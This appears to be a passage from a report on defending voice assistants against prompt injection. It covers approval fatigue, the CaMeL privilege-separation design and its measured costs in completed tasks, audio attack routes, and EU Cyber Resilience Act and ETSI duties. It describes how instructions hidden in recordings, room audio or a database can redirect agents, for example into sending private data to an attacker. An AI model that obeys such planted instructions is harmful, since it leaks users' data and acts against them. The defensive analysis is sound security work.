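
Even a strict approval rule fails if the owner approves everything. After a hundred genuine requests in a row, many people would probably approve the next one without reading it, a habit usually called approval fatigue. Suppose an assistant asked for approval of all 140 of the example household's weekly requests, and someone attacked the household once a year. Only one approval request in about 7,300 would be malicious. If the assistant asked only about the two requests a week that involve money or private messages, the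 share would be one in 105, and the owner would have more reason to read each one.

Interviews about smart speakers suggest that people have little patience for extra steps. For *Blackout and Obfuscator*, Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues (2018) visited 24 homes and had 30 people try three ways of stopping a speaker from listening. These were the speaker's mute button, a remote-controlled power socket and a device that jammed the microphone with ultrasound, exploiting the same weakness as inaudible commands. Everyone found the mute button the least convenient, because they had to walk over to the speaker.

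The remote controls were more popular, but people complained that they already owned too many remotes and kept losing them. Some participants objected to all three methods because they had bought the speaker to make requests spontaneously and would now have to check whether it was listening before speaking to it. A few did not know the mute button existed. Others saw little need for protection because they thought their conversations were too dull to interest anyone.

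Chandrasekaran and colleagues recorded people's opinions during visits of about 90 minutes but did not track how often they muted their speakers over the following months. They also did not study approval requests, so their interviews are only indirect evidence about approval fatigue. People might also accept more effort to protect a bank account than to protect everyday conversations. Still, if walking across a room is too much trouble, many owners will probably leave an optional purchase code switched off.

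### Keeping outside material from choosing actions

An assistant could ask for approval less often if recordings, emails and web pages could not determine which actions it takes. The programmer Simon Willison proposed a design for this with two language models, one that has tools but never processes untrusted material and one that processes this material but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a working system based on this idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

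Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize a recorded meeting and email the summary to Sam. The model with tools receives only that request and writes a short program that gets a summary of the recording and sends it to Sam. Ordinary software runs the program. When the program needs the summary, the software passes the recording to the model without tools and stores the answer without showing it to the first model. A malicious instruction in the recording can make the summary wrong, but it cannot add a second email, because the program was complete before either model processed the recording.

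An attacker might still change the details of an action in the program. If the user asks to send the summary to "whoever chaired the meeting", the address has to come from the recording, and the attacker could supply a false one. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that data against rules before every tool call. A rule could forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

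According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), privilege separation offers a guarantee that detectors and extra training do not. An attacker can completely fool the model that processes the recording and still be unable to make it use a tool.

Simpler versions give weaker protection. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes two agents, one that reads outside material and another that receives a structured summary of it and can use the dangerous tools. In its test, 63.7 per cent of the injected instructions still leaked into the summaries. The fixed format made them hard to act on, but the second agent received them, so a better-written instruction might have worked. In CaMeL, the model that plans the actions does not receive the summary.

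### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which several agents share the work, using five language models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. Their extended version of CaMeL reduced the rate to 0.0 per cent. It also completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

Other teams measured a much larger loss of task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *Kairos* (2026), about another competitor, also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent.

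Competitors have an interest in making CaMeL appear to perform poorly on tasks, and the *SecureClaw* team had to adapt its software to run the comparison. But the rules about where data may go probably explain much of the disagreement. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with the separation of models but without any of these rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that without the rules, CaMeL did about as well as the paper's own system, but with them it completed 18 of 48 tasks, roughly half as many.

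The strict rules blocked useful work because many ordinary tasks involve the same steps as an attack. Forwarding an invoice to an address given in an email is a normal request, but it also sends private information to an address that an outsider supplied. A similar system, TypeGuard, lost almost half of its completed tasks when its rules were switched on. The TypeGuard paper suggests asking the user in cases like the invoice. That would recover some of the tasks, but asking often would bring back approval fatigue.

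Defences may interfere less with an agent's work as designs improve. On a set of open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent and completed 51.7 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 53.3 per cent for an unprotected agent. Performance during attacks fell more, from 55.5 per cent without Kairos to 37.1 per cent with it. Only Kairos's inventors have reported these figures.

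### When the sound is the request

These tests used text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that work from screenshots. In that paper, a basic version cost $5.40 in model fees for 17 tasks, and adding a consistency check raised the cost to $11.57. There appears to be no published test of CaMeL or a similar design with audio input.

The design should carry over fairly well to recordings that arrive as files. The assistant could pass a recording only to the model without tools, so a request for a summary would produce a program with no step for reading the calendar or sending email. That would probably have stopped the attack in AudioHijack's calendar test. It would not have stopped the five kinds of misbehaviour that need no tools, such as stating a falsehood or giving the user a phishing link, because the model that processes the recording also writes the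 summary.

Separation protects much less against a command played in the room, because CaMeL trusts the user's request and the assistant would treat the command as part of it. The model with tools would write a program to carry out the attacker's command, and the software would run it. Liu and colleagues, who overlaid speech on the user's own, treat only the user's voice as a trustworthy source of instructions, but a microphone captures that voice and all other sound in the room in one signal.

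Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar failure in text. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database. One agent included the database's contents in its request to another, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent private data to the attacker. Their remedy is to pass trusted instructions and untrusted data separately. A voice assistant would need to separate trusted and untrusted voices in the same way, which requires speaker checks and voice separation that still make many mistakes. Until those improve, requiring approval on a phone for payments is likely to protect better against spoken commands than CaMeL would.

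Wang and colleagues note that few tests follow a failure from the sound to the action. They recommend recording separately what the assistant heard, what it accepted as an instruction, what it proposed, what the software authorised and what happened. Such records would show how many bad requests each limit stopped.

### Duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products sold in the European Union, lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as class I important products. The definition, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025), covers products that respond to spoken or written requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices in the home, including smart speakers. According to the legal site Alston Privacy, important products face a stricter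 procedure for proving compliance than most other products.

Only part of the Act applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting. They have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 to give a full notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that this duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. The duty would apply if criminals began using inaudible commands against a speaker, but a laboratory demonstration alone would probably not trigger it.

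The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). One duty that bears directly on voice attacks is in the Act's annexes, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, which require a product to protect commands against manipulation that the user has not authorised. But products that reach the market before that date are generally exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. A speaker sold in 2026 could therefore be used for years without having to meet them.

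Manufacturers will be able to use a technical standard as one voluntary way to comply. The European standards body ETSI published a draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), in July 2026. CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards* reports that the approval process for the 17 standards was due to run from September to November. The draft requires a way to stop the microphone from recording, and on a speaker, only a physical control on the device may turn recording back on. This prevents an attacker from reopening the microphone remotely, but it also makes users walk across the room to the speaker, which people in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study disliked.

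The draft also requires assistants to check who is using functions that can cause harm, with those checks on by default. The strength of the check depends on the possible harm and on where the device is. ETSI counts a microphone as a physical interface for people. If spoken requests fall under the rules for local use of such interfaces, an assistant in a private home would need no check for low-harm functions, a basic one for medium-harm functions and a stronger one for the most harmful. These checks apply only where the assistant restricts who may do what. A product with good reason to treat all its users alike may give every user the permissions the product needs.

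The draft sets the lightest requirements for the home because it assumes that the owner and trusted people fully control physical access to a private house or flat. But a television can play speech in a locked living room, and sound from a neighbour's loudspeaker can come in through an open window. Under that reading of the rules, a manufacturer could meet the standard with an assistant that obeyed commands from either source for any low-harm function.
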